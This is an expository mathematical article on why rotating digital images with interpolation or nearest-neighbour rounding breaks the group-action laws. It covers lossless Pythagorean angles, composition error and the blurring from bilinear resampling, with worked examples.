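# Why rotating a digital image is not an exact group action

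## What a group action requires and what software does to rotate an image

Rotating a digital image means computing, from one grid of brightness values, a second grid that shows the same picture turned about its centre. Photo editors do this, as do scanners when they straighten a page. People who train image classifiers rotate images to make extra training examples or to check whether a classifier still recognises a tilted object. In geometry, a turn of 30 degrees followed by a turn of 20 degrees is a turn of 50 degrees, and a turn of −30 degrees completely undoes a turn of 30 degrees. Mathematicians describe this by saying that rotations form a group that acts on the plane.

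The operation on pixels usually has neither property. Software has to estimate brightness at points where the original has no pixel, and it discards whatever rotates out of the frame, so two rotations in a row generally give a different array from a single rotation by the combined angle. The difference is often too small to see and is harmless for most purposes. It matters for exact claims, such as that a classifier's answer never changes under rotation or that no rotated version of a photograph can fool it, because arguments for such claims tend to assume the group laws.

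A greyscale image with N rows and N columns is a *pixel array* whose entries are brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour image is three such arrays, which software treats alike. We place the pixel centres on a square lattice with spacing 1 and the centre of rotation at the origin, in the middle of the array. For N = 3 the coordinates in each direction are −1, 0 and 1. For N = 4 they are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

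### Groups of rotations

A *group* is a set with a rule that combines any two of its elements into a third element of the same set. The rule must be associative, meaning (gh)k = g(hk). There must be an identity element e with eg = ge = g, and every element g must have an inverse g⁻¹ with g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = e.

The rotations of the plane about the origin satisfy all this, and the standard name for their group is SO(2). The rotation by θ, written r_θ, sends the point (x, y) to

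(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

Applying r_β and then r_α gives r_(α+β), by the addition formulas for sine and cosine. The identity is r_0, and the inverse of r_θ is r_(−θ). Angles that differ by 360 degrees describe the same rotation.

The four *quarter turns*, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, form a subgroup of this group, because combining any two of them gives another of the four. For example, 180 plus 270 is 450 degrees, which is the same rotation as 90. This subgroup is C4, the cyclic group of order four. Its generator, r_90, can be computed without trigonometry because it sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

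Many natural sets of rotations are not groups. For example, the rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, a reasonable range for the tilt of a handheld camera, include the identity and the inverse of each member, but two 20-degree rotations combine into a 40-degree rotation, which is outside the range.

### Group actions and orbits

So far the elements move points. To say that a group does something to images, one needs a map T_g from images to images for every element g, and the maps have to fit together. Gardaa and Blaser (2025), in *RotaTouille*, a paper on neural networks for the outlines of shapes, give the standard definition of a *group action*, which has two conditions:

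T_e x = x for every x,

T_g T_h x = T_(gh) x for every x and every g and h.

The first is the identity axiom. The second is the *composition law*, and for rotations it reads T_α T_β x = T_(α+β) x.

The definition implies that every map T_g has an inverse, the map of g⁻¹. Applying T_g and then the map of g⁻¹ gives the map of g⁻¹g = e by the composition law, and that map does nothing by the identity axiom. The same argument works in the other order. Every map in a group action is therefore a bijection, meaning that two different images never produce the same output and every image is the output of some image. If even one map in a family sends two different images to the same result, the family is not an action, whatever the other maps are.

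Gardaa and Blaser check the two axioms for contours, which they store as a list of n points in the complex plane. Rotating a contour multiplies every point by a complex number w of length one. A second rotation by w′ gives a total factor of w′w, which is also a rotation, so the composition law holds. A contour is finite data, as an image is, so finiteness alone is not the obstacle for images. A contour stores the positions of its points and can update them, whereas an image stores brightness at positions that stay fixed while the picture turns.

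The *orbit* of an image is the set of images that the group's maps can produce from it. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) illustrates this with three-pixel images and sideways shifts in which a pixel that leaves one side returns on the other. The orbit of [1, 2, 3] then has three members, [1, 2, 3], [3, 1, 2] and [2, 3, 1], while the orbit of the black image [0, 0, 0] has one.

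Under a group action, "y is reachable from x" is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because the identity leaves every image unchanged, symmetric because y = T_g x implies x = T_(g⁻¹) y, and transitive because y = T_g x and z = T_h y imply z = T_(hg) x. The orbits therefore divide the space of images into disjoint classes, and starting from any image in a class gives the same orbit.

Bouchacourt and colleagues include the wraparound to make the shifts invertible. Without it, pixels that leave the frame are lost and zeros fill the opposite edge. A shift of zero places still does nothing, so the identity axiom holds. But shifting [1, 2, 3] one place right and then one place left gives [1, 2, 0], which no single shift of [1, 2, 3] produces, so reachability by a single shift is not transitive. It is not symmetric either, because every image becomes black after a shift of three places, and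 a black image stays black under every shift. Rotating a pixel array also loses pixels at the corners, and it has a separate problem in the interior.

### Rotating a continuous image

On images without pixels, rotation is a genuine action. Let a *continuous image* be a function f that gives a brightness f(p) to every point p of the infinite plane. Rotating it by θ produces the image R_θ f, defined by

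(R_θ f)(p) = f(r_(−θ) p).

The minus sign is there because the brightness that ends up at p started at the point that r_θ carries to p. Checking the axioms takes two lines:

(R_0 f)(p) = f(r_0 p) = f(p),

(R_α R_β f)(p) = (R_β f)(r_(−α) p) = f(r_(−β) r_(−α) p) = f(r_(−(α+β)) p) = (R_(α+β) f)(p).

For rotations by every angle to act as a group on images, the images must be defined on a region that every rotation maps to itself, such as the infinite plane or a disc centered on the point of rotation. A square does not meet this requirement, because its corners fall outside the original frame when it is rotated by 45 degrees about its center.

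An image is ideally a function on the plane, but a digital image gives values only on a grid. Kumar, Parada-Mayorga and Ribeiro (2023) point out in *Lie Group Algebra Convolutional Filters* that most rotations are not defined on such functions. For example, rotating the pixel centre (1, 0) by 30 degrees about the origin moves it to about (0.87, 0.5), where there is no pixel. Quarter turns are defined because they map the grid onto itself. *Optimal translational-rotational invariant dictionaries for images* (2019) accordingly treats an image as a function on a centred square lattice, where the 90-degree turns form a cyclic group of order four and need no interpolation.

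Bouchacourt and colleagues write that common two-dimensional affine transformations (shifts, rotations, scalings and their combinations) respect the properties of a group, which is true on the plane but needs qualifying for pixel arrays. Their experiments rotate handwritten digits by ten evenly spaced angles, and most of those angles do not map the pixel grid onto itself.

### What the software does

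Libraries rotate an image by inverse mapping, which works backwards from the output. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, the manual page of a widely used open-source vision library, describes how the function computes the position of a "donor" in the source for each destination pixel and copies the value it finds there. Libraries work in this direction because rotating each input pixel's position by θ and assigning its brightness to the nearest output pixel would give some output pixels two values and others none.

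1. Take the centre p of an output pixel and turn it back by θ, to q = r_(−θ) p.
2. Work out a brightness at q from the input pixels around it. This is *interpolation*. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the closest pixel; the bilinear rule averages the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones; the bicubic rule uses sixteen.
3. Where q, or one of the pixels that the interpolation rule needs, lies outside the input array, use a substitute value. This is *padding*.
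4. Do this for the N by N output positions and no others, which crops the result to the original frame.
5. Round every value to a whole number from 0 to 255, if the image is in the usual 8-bit format.

Users can make the choices in steps 2 and 3 themselves, though many never do. According to OpenCV's current documentation, the general-purpose function warpAffine interpolates bilinearly by default and pads with a constant value of zero, which is black. Step 5 is easy to overlook. OpenCV returns output of the same type as the input, so an 8-bit image comes back in 8 bits.

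For N = 4 and θ = 30 degrees, the output pixel at (0.5, 0.5) rotates back to q = (0.683, 0.183), which lies between the four pixels at (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). Their bilinear weights are 0.558, 0.125, 0.259 and 0.058. If their brightnesses are 200, 100, 50 and 40, the weighted average is 139.37, and the program stores 139. The corner pixel at (1.5, 1.5) rotates back to (2.049, 0.549), where two of the four neighbours would be at x = 2.5, outside the array. The program uses padding for those two, which together have about 55 per cent of the weight in the new corner value.

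The whole procedure, leaving the rounding aside, has a compact form:

T_θ = S R_θ J.

The maps apply from right to left. J turns the array into a continuous image by surrounding the pixels with padding and using the interpolation rule to fill the space between their centres. R_θ is the exact rotation of continuous images defined above. S samples the rotated image at the N by N pixel centres, which also crops it. The resulting map T_θ from arrays to arrays is a *pixel rotation*. With 8-bit storage, a fourth map after S rounds each value, changing it by at most half a grey level.

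Kumar and colleagues arrive at nearly the same formula. Their J turns an array into an image in which each pixel is a patch of constant brightness. They rotate this image exactly, use an interpolation map to convert the result back into patches aligned with the grid, and read the new array from those patches. They also note that the operator depends only on the geometry of the grid, so a program can compute it once, in advance, as a sparse matrix. For example, a 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so T_θ is a 784 by 784 matrix. With black padding and bilinear interpolation, each of its rows has at most four non-zero entries.

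In T_θ = S R_θ J, the middle factor satisfies the group laws exactly, so any failure must come from S and J. Building a continuous image from an array and sampling it without rotating it returns the same array, provided the interpolation rule passes through the pixel values, as the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and ordinary bicubic rules do. S J is then the identity on arrays, so T_0 = S R_0 J = S J changes nothing and the identity axiom holds. The axiom can fail with other software, because some spline rules smooth the data even at the pixel centres, and some programs blank the corners of every image, even when the rotation angle is zero. The opposite order, J S, samples a continuous image and fills in the gaps again, which does not usually return the original image.

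In *Vector Nonlocal Euclidean Median* (2016), a paper about small image patches and their rotated copies, rotating a patch and then sampling it gives a different result from sampling it and then rotating the samples. The difference depends on the angle, the image and the interpolation algorithm. Photographing a turned scene f gives S R_θ f, while turning the photograph gives S R_θ J S f. The discrepancy is S R_θ (f − J S f), the interpolation error sampled at the rotated positions. The paper assumes that this effect is negligible, treats J S as the identity, and on that basis defines an action of SO(2) on discrete patches. The assumption is reasonable for its purpose, but it is exactly what would have to be proved to show that pixel rotations compose. Two successive pixel rotations are S R_α J S R_β J, and deleting the J S in the middle leaves S R_(α+β) J, a single rotation by α+β, as the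 composition law requires.

Satisfying the identity axiom therefore does little to establish the other requirements. A rotation can also be invertible without obeying the composition law. Bilinear weights change continuously with the angle, so for a very small θ the matrix T_θ is close to the identity matrix and has an inverse, which means the rotation loses no information. That inverse is not T_(−θ), because rotating back averages the pixels a second time instead of undoing the first averaging.

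### Invariance and equivariance

A function h is *invariant* if rotating its input leaves its output the same, h(T_θ x) = h(x), for every input x and every θ under consideration. An invariant classifier that labels a photograph "cat" also labels every rotated version of it "cat". A function F is *equivariant* if its output changes in a way that corresponds to the change in its input. Bouchacourt and colleagues write this with one family of maps on the inputs and another on the outputs. In the present notation, F(T_θ x) = T′_θ F(x), where T′_θ is the effect of a rotation by θ on outputs. Invariance is the special case in which T′_θ does nothing. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan should be equivariant, because the outline should turn with the scan.

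Either property can hold for some elements of a group and fail for others. Gardaa and Blaser give the example of a pooling layer in their own networks that summarises each block of p neighbouring points by one value. The output shifts along with the input when the shift is a multiple of p, but generally not when the shift is one place. Similarly, a quarter turn only rearranges an image's pixels, so the average brightness stays exactly the same, but turning an image with a bright corner by 30 degrees pushes part of that corner out of the frame and lowers the average.

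Neither definition requires the maps to form a group action, so we can ask whether a classifier h is invariant under the pixel rotations T_θ that software performs. If h(T_θ x) = h(x) for all arrays x and all angles θ, then h(T_α T_β x) = h(T_β x) = h(x), and the same holds for any number of successive rotations. Under a group action, every such sequence equals a single rotation. Successive pixel rotations, however, can produce arrays that no single rotation of x produces, and h must give the same answer on all of them.

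## Rotation that only moves pixels: quarter turns and nearest-neighbour rounding

Interpolation computes new brightness values, so a second rotation starts from those instead of the originals. A program can avoid this by copying one input pixel to each output position. For quarter turns, this gives an exact group action. For every other angle, the program has to round positions to the grid, and what the rounding destroys depends on the arithmetic properties of the angle.

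### The four rotations that keep the grid

Only rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can carry every pixel centre to a pixel centre. After a rotation by θ, two horizontal neighbours p and p + (1, 0) differ by the vector (cos θ, sin θ). If both land on pixel centres, cos θ and sin θ must be whole numbers, because any two pixel centres differ by whole numbers in both coordinates. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, one of them is 0 and the other is 1 or −1, which happens only at these four angles.

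The argument uses only the difference between two pixel centres, so it holds for both even and odd N. At any angle other than a quarter turn, two neighbouring pixels never both land on pixel centres, although single pixels can. For example, the rotation with cosine 4/5 and sine 3/5, about 36.87 degrees, moves (5, 0) exactly to (4, 3) but moves (4, 0) to (3.2, 2.4).

Quarter turns map the pixel array onto itself. In an N by N array, the x and y coordinates of the pixel centres both run from −(N−1)/2 to (N−1)/2 in steps of 1, so the negative of any coordinate is also a coordinate. The turn by 90 degrees takes (x, y) to (−y, x), so it sends every pixel centre to a pixel centre in the same array. For N = 4, for example, (0.5, 1.5) goes to (−1.5, 0.5). No two pixels land in the same place, so T_90 is a permutation of the array's entries. The turns by 180 and 270 degrees apply this permutation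 two and three times, so the composition law holds exactly.

All this requires rotating about the centre of the array. Turning by 90 degrees about some other point a is the same as turning about the centre and then shifting the picture by a − r_90 a. If a = (0.5, 0.5), the shift is (1, 0), so one column leaves the frame and padding fills a column on the opposite side. A programmer can easily cause this by entering N/2 as the centre when the pixels in a row are numbered from 0 to N−1. The centre is actually at (N−1)/2, so N/2 is half a pixel off in both directions. If a = (0.25, 0), the shift is (0.25, −0.25), and the program has to interpolate even for a quarter turn.

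### Rounding to the nearest pixel

For other angles, the simplest rule is to send each pixel to the grid position nearest to where the rotation puts it. A program finds this position, written D_θ(p), by rounding each coordinate of r_θ p separately. In *Discretizations of Isometries*, Guihéneuf (2015) studies this map on an infinite grid, without considering the frame or its corners. A *nearest-neighbour rotation* uses inverse mapping, so the output pixel at p copies the input pixel at D_(−θ)(p).

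Unlike r_θ, the rounded map can send two grid points to the same place. The two rotated positions then lie in the same unit square around a grid point, so they differ by less than 1 in each coordinate and their squared distance is less than 2. Rotation preserves distance, and the squared distance between two different grid points is a whole number, so it must be 1, which makes the points horizontal or vertical neighbours. *Rotation on the Digital Plane* (Hannusch and Pethő, 2021) gives this argument for rounding down, and it also works for rounding to the nearest. Three grid points cannot all be neighbours of one another, so at most two can land on the same position.

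How often this happens is a matter of areas. Take an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The rotated positions of two horizontal neighbours differ by (cos θ, sin θ). Both fall in the same unit square only if the first lies in a rectangle at the square's lower left, with sides 1 − cos θ and 1 − sin θ. For vertical neighbours the difference is (−sin θ, cos θ), and the corresponding rectangle has the same area. If the rotated positions spread evenly over the unit squares, collisions therefore occur at a rate of 2(1 − cos θ)(1 − sin θ) per pixel. Over a large region there are as many pixels as positions, so each collision leaves one position empty. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the rate also equals (cos θ + sin θ − 1)², and the share of grid positions that receive a pixel is

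1 − (cos θ + sin θ − 1)².

Guihéneuf derives this formula differently. He draws a unit square around every rotated grid point and measures the area the squares leave uncovered, which consists of small square gaps with sides of length cos θ + sin θ − 1. The covered share is 97.5 per cent at 10 degrees, 86.6 per cent at 30 degrees, and at its minimum, 82.8 per cent, at 45 degrees.

Inverse mapping leaves no holes in the output, but it still loses pixels, because no output pixel copies the input pixels that D_(−θ) misses. D_(−θ) misses the same share as D_θ, because turns by −θ and 90 − θ differ only by a quarter turn, and swapping sine and cosine doesn't change the formula. A nearest-neighbour rotation by 30 degrees thus drops about 13 per cent of the input pixels and copies an equal number twice.

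The formula requires the rotated positions to be evenly spread. Guihéneuf calls a rotation with this property totally irrational. A rotation of the plane has this property whenever cos θ or sin θ is irrational, because spreading fails only if the rotation carries some nonzero whole-number vector to another whole-number vector. Then cos θ and sin θ are both fractions whose denominator is the vector's squared length. The three angles above all meet the irrationality condition.

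When the cosine and sine are both fractions, the true share can be above or below the formula's value. Guihéneuf's thesis, *Spatial discretizations of generic dynamical systems* (2016), explains that the formula then gives the average share over all possible shifts of the rotated grid against the original one. With the centre on a grid point, a rotation with cosine 15/17 and sine 8/17 (about 28 degrees) fills 13 of every 17 positions, or 76.5 per cent, while the formula gives 87.5. The points (4, 0) and (5, 0), for example, both go to (4, 2). At cosine 4/5 and sine 3/5, the true share is 100 per cent, while the formula gives 84.

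Hannusch and Pethő's theorem includes an exception that conflicts with these figures. It states that when cos θ and sin θ are equal or differ by a fraction, as at 45 degrees, the lost pixels have density zero. The proof treats the whole numbers u − v and u + v as equal up to sign, but they can vary separately. The rotated positions at 45 degrees therefore spread evenly, and the loss is 17.2 per cent, the largest for any angle.

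### Many rotations in a row

A second nearest-neighbour rotation copies from an array that has already lost pixels, so the share of original pixels that survive cannot rise. Guihéneuf proves that this share tends to 0 for a generic sequence of rotations. "Generic" is a topological term. Two sequences of angles are close if every angle in one is close to the corresponding angle in the other. For any sequence and any target share, however small, arbitrarily small changes to the angles can make the surviving share eventually fall below the target. The share also falls below the target for every sequence close enough to the changed one.

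The proof follows pairs of surviving points. If the survivors have density D, then for some nonzero vector of limited length, at least a share D/2 of the survivors have another survivor at that offset. Rotating and rounding turns this difference into one of the grid vectors around its rotated position. One of these is shorter than the original difference, provided that the rotated vector does not fall exactly on the grid, which a small adjustment of the angle ensures. A fixed positive fraction of the pairs takes the shorter difference. Squared lengths are whole numbers, so after finitely many such steps some pairs of survivors have difference zero, which means they have merged. Repeating the argument makes the density as low as we like. Software applies the rounded maps in the reverse order, but the result still holds because the number of rotations needed depends only on the target share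 and the size of the permitted adjustments.

There are simple exceptions, such as sequences of quarter turns, which lose nothing however long they are. The theorem also does not determine what happens with randomly chosen angles, since a generic set of sequences can have probability zero. Guihéneuf simulated 50 random sequences of up to 200 rotations, drawing each angle uniformly from the full circle. The average surviving share appeared to fall toward 0, but more slowly than exponentially. In 2015 he left the limit for independent random rotations as an open question.

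The rounding rule also matters. Cutting off the fractional part of each rotated coordinate moves points toward the centre. Hannusch and Pethő cite a result by Diamond and colleagues that, unless the angle is a quarter turn, repeating a rotation with this rule eventually carries every grid point to the centre.

### Angles at which rounding loses nothing

Some angles other than quarter turns lose no pixels. By the share formula, every angle with an irrational cosine or sine loses some, because cos θ + sin θ is greater than 1 strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. The only remaining candidates are the angles of right triangles with whole-number sides.

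The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 gives the simplest case, cos θ = 4/5 and sin θ = 3/5. The rotation carries a grid point (x, y) to

((4x − 3y)/5, (3x + 4y)/5).

Both coordinates are multiples of one fifth, so neither is ever halfway between two whole numbers, and it makes no difference how the program rounds halves. The rounding error e is the rotated position minus the grid point the program rounds it to. The only errors that occur are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.4), (−0.2, −0.4), (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.2). One pixel in five lands exactly on the grid, and for the others the error has length √0.2, about 0.447.

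Rotating the grid point D_θ(p) by −θ takes it to p − r_(−θ) e before rounding. Rotation does not change the length of e, so this position is at most 0.447 from p. Each of its coordinates is then within one half of the corresponding coordinate of p, and rounding returns exactly p. The opposite rotation therefore undoes the first without loss, and the same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that every grid position receives a pixel. Arrays with even N behave the same way. There the pixel at (0.5, 0.5) lands at (0.1, 0.7) and rounds back to (0.5, 0.5), with an error of (−0.4, 0.2), which is already on the list.

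Nouvel and Rémila study rounded rotations in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations* and in earlier work, which contains the complete list of lossless angles. *Characterization of bijective discretized rotations by Gaussian integers* (Roussillon and Coeurjolly, 2014) gives a shorter proof. Up to quarter turns and the direction of rotation, the lossless angles are the smallest angles of the integer-sided right triangles whose hypotenuse is one longer than the longer leg. The first four triangles are 3-4-5, 5-12-13, 7-24-25 and 9-40-41, which give angles of 36.87, 22.62, 16.26 and 12.68 degrees. The list is infinite, and the angles approach 0.

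Every right triangle whose sides are whole numbers with no common factor comes from two whole numbers p > q, with legs p² − q² and 2pq and hypotenuse c = p² + q². Roussillon and Coeurjolly rescale the problem so that the possible rounding errors become the whole-number points inside a tilted square of area c. The errors of the opposite rotation become the whole-number points inside the mirror image of that square. Rounding loses nothing if and only if the two squares contain the same whole-number points. If p = q + 1, both contain just the points with |x| + |y| ≤ q. For the 3-4-5 triangle, q = 1, so these points are the centre and its four neighbours, which correspond to the five errors above. If p is larger than q + 1, some whole-number point lies in one square and outside the other. This happens for the 8-15-17 triangle, with p = 4 and q = 1, which produced the collision at (4, 2).

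The argument from error length works only for 3-4-5. Errors for 7-24-25, for example, can be 0.6 pixels long. The opposite rotation still undoes every rotation on the list, because the errors in both directions correspond to the same whole-number points.

Hannusch and Pethő prove that rounding down is lossless only at quarter turns. They remark, leaving the proof to the reader, that the same holds for rounding to the nearest grid point. This remark is false, because the 3-4-5 rotation is lossless with rounding to the nearest. Consistent with their theorem, the same rotation does lose a pixel with rounding down, since it sends (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), which rounds down to (0, 0), where the centre pixel already is.

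### Undoing a rotation is not composing two

Small bilinear rotations have inverses but still break the composition law. The 3-4-5 rotation with nearest-neighbour rounding breaks it too, even though the opposite rotation undoes it exactly. Rotating a single bright pixel at (3, 0) by 36.87 degrees takes it to (2.4, 1.8), which rounds to (2, 2). A second rotation by the same angle takes it to (0.4, 2.8), which rounds to (0, 3). A single rotation by the combined angle, 73.74 degrees, takes the original pixel to (0.84, 2.88), which rounds to (1, 3) instead.

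The doubled angle has cosine 16/25 − 9/25 = 7/25 and sine 24/25. A single rotation by it takes (3, 0) to (0.84, 2.88), which rounds to (1, 3), one pixel away from the result of rotating twice. The doubled angle is also on the lossless list, because it comes from the 7-24-25 triangle, so no step in either procedure loses information. Both procedures permute the infinite grid, but they are different permutations.

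Such errors add up over longer sequences. Nouvel and Rémila tell of a solar-system simulation in fixed-precision arithmetic that first predicted that the earth would collide with the sun within ten years. The programmers traced this to rounding errors that accumulated with each rotation.

The same paper gives two partial remedies. Because no position receives more than two pixels, a program can store an image in two layers and keep both pixels wherever they collide. This makes rounding lossless at every angle but requires a second array. To repair composition, the program also stores each pixel's starting position, which an ordinary image file does not contain. From these positions it can recover the total rotation so far, to a precision that depends on the size of the image, and add the next rotation without rounding positions that are already rounded. The result stays within one rounding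 of a true rotation by an angle very close to α + β.

### A finite image has finitely many nearest-neighbour rotations

As θ grows, the position r_θ p of a pixel moves continuously along a circle, but the grid point it rounds to changes only when a coordinate passes a half-integer (a whole number plus one half). Nouvel and Rémila call the angles at which this happens for some pixel *hinge angles*. Each circle crosses the half-integer lines only finitely often, and a finite image has finitely many pixels, so there are finitely many hinge angles. Between consecutive hinge angles, every pixel keeps its rounded position, so the output does not change.

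In a 3 by 3 array, the middle edge pixels, such as (1, 0), have a coordinate that reaches a half at 30 and 60 degrees, and the corners have one at about 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. The pattern repeats every quarter turn, which makes 16 hinge angles and 16 intervals. Below 24.3 degrees the rotation does nothing. Between 24.3 and 30 degrees the four corner positions copy neighbouring edge pixels and the other pixels don't change, so the original corner values disappear. Between 30 and 60 degrees the eight outer pixels all move one place around the ring. Rotation by 45 degrees, which has the worst loss on a large grid, therefore loses nothing here. Guihéneuf's shares describe large grids and can be far off on very small ones.

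For larger images, Nouvel and Rémila bound the count. A pixel's two coordinates and the half-integer line it meets determine each hinge angle. If every pixel lies within distance m of the centre, each of these three numbers has at most 2m possible values, so there are fewer than 8m³ hinge angles. There can be a different rotation in each interval between hinge angles, and another at each hinge angle itself, where the outcome depends on how the program rounds halves. This gives at most twice as many different rotations as hinge angles. For a 29 by 29 image, m = 20 suffices, and the bounds are 64,000 hinge angles and 128,000 rotations. The true numbers are smaller because several choices can give the same angle. Nouvel and Rémila's algorithm lists and sorts the hinge angles using only whole-number arithmetic, then produces each rotated image from the previous one by changing only the pixels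 that move. This takes a number of pixel updates proportional to m³, compared with m⁵ for recomputing every image from the start. The list also makes it possible to check a classifier on every nearest-neighbour rotation of an image.

On a finite image, the distinction between rational and irrational angles also stops mattering, because every angle in an interval gives the same map. The 3-4-5 rotation, by about 36.87 degrees, has rounding errors of at most 0.4 in either coordinate, so a coordinate must shift by at least 0.1 before a pixel's destination changes. On a 29 by 29 image, changing the angle by up to a quarter of a degree shifts every coordinate by less than that, so all these angles move the pixels exactly as the 3-4-5 rotation does.

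Nearest-neighbour rotations cannot satisfy the composition law on any array larger than a single pixel. For small enough θ, every pixel rounds back to its own position, so T_θ is the identity. If the composition law held, applying T_θ n times would equal T_(nθ), so T_(nθ) would also be the identity for every n. Every angle is a multiple of some small enough θ, so every rotation would leave the image unchanged, including the quarter turns, which do move pixels. On a 29 by 29 image, T_θ is the identity for angles up to about 2 degrees in either direction. Ninety successive nearest-neighbour rotations by 1 degree therefore leave the image unchanged, while one rotation by 90 degrees turns it on its side.

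## Rotation that blends pixels: interpolation and the loss at each resampling

Nearest-neighbour rotation keeps brightness values intact but puts pixels in slightly wrong places or drops them. Blending rules such as bilinear interpolation sample the image at the exact rotated position, but they have to estimate the brightness there from nearby pixels. Ninety successive bilinear rotations by 1 degree therefore turn a picture by 90 degrees but also blur it.

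### The composition error

To keep cropping out of the calculation, let the grid extend without end in every direction, with zeros outside the original array. S then reads a value at every grid point and discards nothing at the edges. Two rotations in a row differ from a single rotation by the combined angle only in the J S between R_α and R_β, so subtracting gives

T_α T_β − T_(α+β) = S R_α (J S − Id) R_β J,

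where Id is the map that changes nothing. The difference between the arrays T_α T_β x and T_(α+β) x is the *composition error* for the image x. Its usual measure is the Euclidean or ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

The formula also shows where the loss occurs. R_β J x is a continuous image, correctly rotated by β, and (J S − Id) R_β J x is the change made by sampling that image and interpolating again. This change is zero at every pixel centre, so it doesn't affect the first output. After the second rotation, S samples between the old pixel centres, where the change is usually not zero, so it affects the second output.

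The error vanishes if the interpolation rule can produce R_β J x from some array y, because then R_β J x = J y, and sampling and refilling J y returns J y. This rarely happens. Thévenaz, Blu and Unser note in their survey chapter *Image Interpolation and Resampling* that after an arbitrary geometric transformation, generally no set of coefficients reproduces the continuous image exactly, so the rebuilt image agrees with the transformed one at the sample points but not necessarily elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues reach the same condition for their images made of constant patches, where rotation gives a well-defined operation on arrays only if the rotated patches line up with the grid again. Otherwise their interpolation map sends different images to the same result and so loses information.

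For bilinear interpolation, a brightness ramp a + bx + cy meets the condition at every angle, because a rotated ramp is another ramp. The image xy does not, because bilinear interpolation reproduces it exactly before the rotation but not after. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (y² − x²)/2, and linear interpolation cannot reproduce a parabola between pixel centres.

### The bilinear rule on a 5 by 5 array

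Let q be the position where the program needs a brightness, and let p be the pixel centre at the lower left of the unit square around q, so that q = p + (a, b) with a and b between 0 and 1. The bilinear value at q is

Bilinear interpolation estimates the value of an image x at the point p + (a, b), where p is a pixel and a and b lie between 0 and 1, as (1 − a)(1 − b) x(p) + a(1 − b) x(p + (1, 0)) + (1 − a) b x(p + (0, 1)) + a b x(p + (1, 1)).

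Equivalently, a pixel at offset (u, v) from q contributes to q with weight (1 − |u|)(1 − |v|), or 0 if |u| or |v| exceeds 1.

Take a 5 by 5 array with pixel centres from −2 to 2 in each direction, where every pixel is 0 except for a 1 at (1, 0), just right of the centre. A rotation by 90 degrees moves the 1 to (0, 1) and leaves every other pixel at 0. Two bilinear rotations by 45 degrees should do the same.

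In the first 45° rotation, the output pixel at (1, 1) maps back to (1.414, 0). That point is 0.414 from the bright pixel at (1, 0), which has value 1, so bilinear interpolation gives the output pixel a value of 0.586. The output pixels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) map back to (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), and each gets 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.207. In the second rotation, the output pixel at (0, 1) maps back to (0.707, 0.707). The four pixels around that point have values 0, 0.207, 0.207 and 0.586, with weights 0.086, 0.207, 0.207 and 0.5, which gives 0.379.

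| Pixel | After one turn of 45° | After two turns of 45° | After one turn of 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.207 | 0.379 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.201 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.586 | 0.121 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.121 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.207 | 0.043 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.043 | 0 |
| All 25 pixels | 1 | 0.908 | 1 |

Of the missing 0.621, 0.529 is now in the neighbouring pixels and 0.092 is lost, though none of it left the frame. The weights that one output pixel puts on its inputs always add up to 1, so a uniform grey image stays uniform, but the total weight that one input pixel receives from all the outputs can differ from 1. In the second rotation, the pixel at (1, 1) contributes only to (0, 1) and (0, 2), with weights 0.5 and 0.343, so about 16 per cent of its brightness is lost. Other input pixels receive a total weight above 1, and over a large area the effect averages out.

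In this example, the composition error has length 0.678, and the image has length 1. After the first turn, the continuous picture still peaks at 1, at the point (0.707, 0.707). No pixel centre lies there, so the array does not record the peak, and interpolating from the four neighbouring pixels gives 0.379 at that point. The second turn carries the point to (0, 1).

### Why bilinear weights blur

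Bilinear weights are never negative and add up to 1, so every new value is a weighted average of four pixels and lies between the darkest and the brightest of them. Blu, Thévenaz and Unser point out in *Linear Interpolation Revitalized* (2004) that, on a straight line through the image, linear interpolation lies above the true curve where the curve is convex and below it where it is concave. Each rotation therefore lowers peaks and fills valleys, and the next rotation starts from the flattened values.

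The loss depends strongly on the scale of the detail. Consider vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately +1 and −1. At a fraction a of the way between two stripes, interpolation gives 1 − 2a, up to sign. A rotation whose cosine or sine is irrational spreads these fractions evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of (1 − 2a)² is then one third. One bilinear rotation removes two thirds of the stripes' energy, meaning the sum of their squared values. For a wave with a period of P pixels, the same averaging leaves a share of

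1 − (1 − cos(2π/P))/3.

A wave with a period of four pixels keeps 67 per cent of its energy after one rotation, and one with a period of eight pixels keeps 90 per cent. The eight-pixel wave looks nearly unchanged after one rotation, but after fifteen in a row it keeps roughly a fifth of its energy.

Guihéneuf illustrates the effect with a photograph that is heavily blurred after repeated rotations by random angles in the image editor Gimp, using linear interpolation. His theorem about disappearing pixels concerns nearest-neighbour rounding, so it does not explain this blur.

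### One rotation may be a quarter turn

If one of the two angles is a quarter turn, the composition law survives interpolation. Turning a continuous image by 90 degrees and then sampling it gives the same array as sampling it first and rearranging the samples, because the turn maps the grid onto itself. In symbols, S R_90 = T_90 S, and therefore

T_90 T_θ = T_90 S R_θ J = S R_90 R_θ J = T_(90+θ).

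The opposite order, T_θ T_90 = T_(θ+90), also requires J T_90 = R_90 J, meaning that rearranging the pixels and then interpolating gives the same picture as interpolating and then turning. This requires the weights to have the same symmetry as the grid. The bilinear weight (1 − |u|)(1 − |v|) does, since a quarter turn replaces the offset (u, v) by (−v, u), which leaves the product unchanged. The usual bicubic, spline and sinc weights do too.

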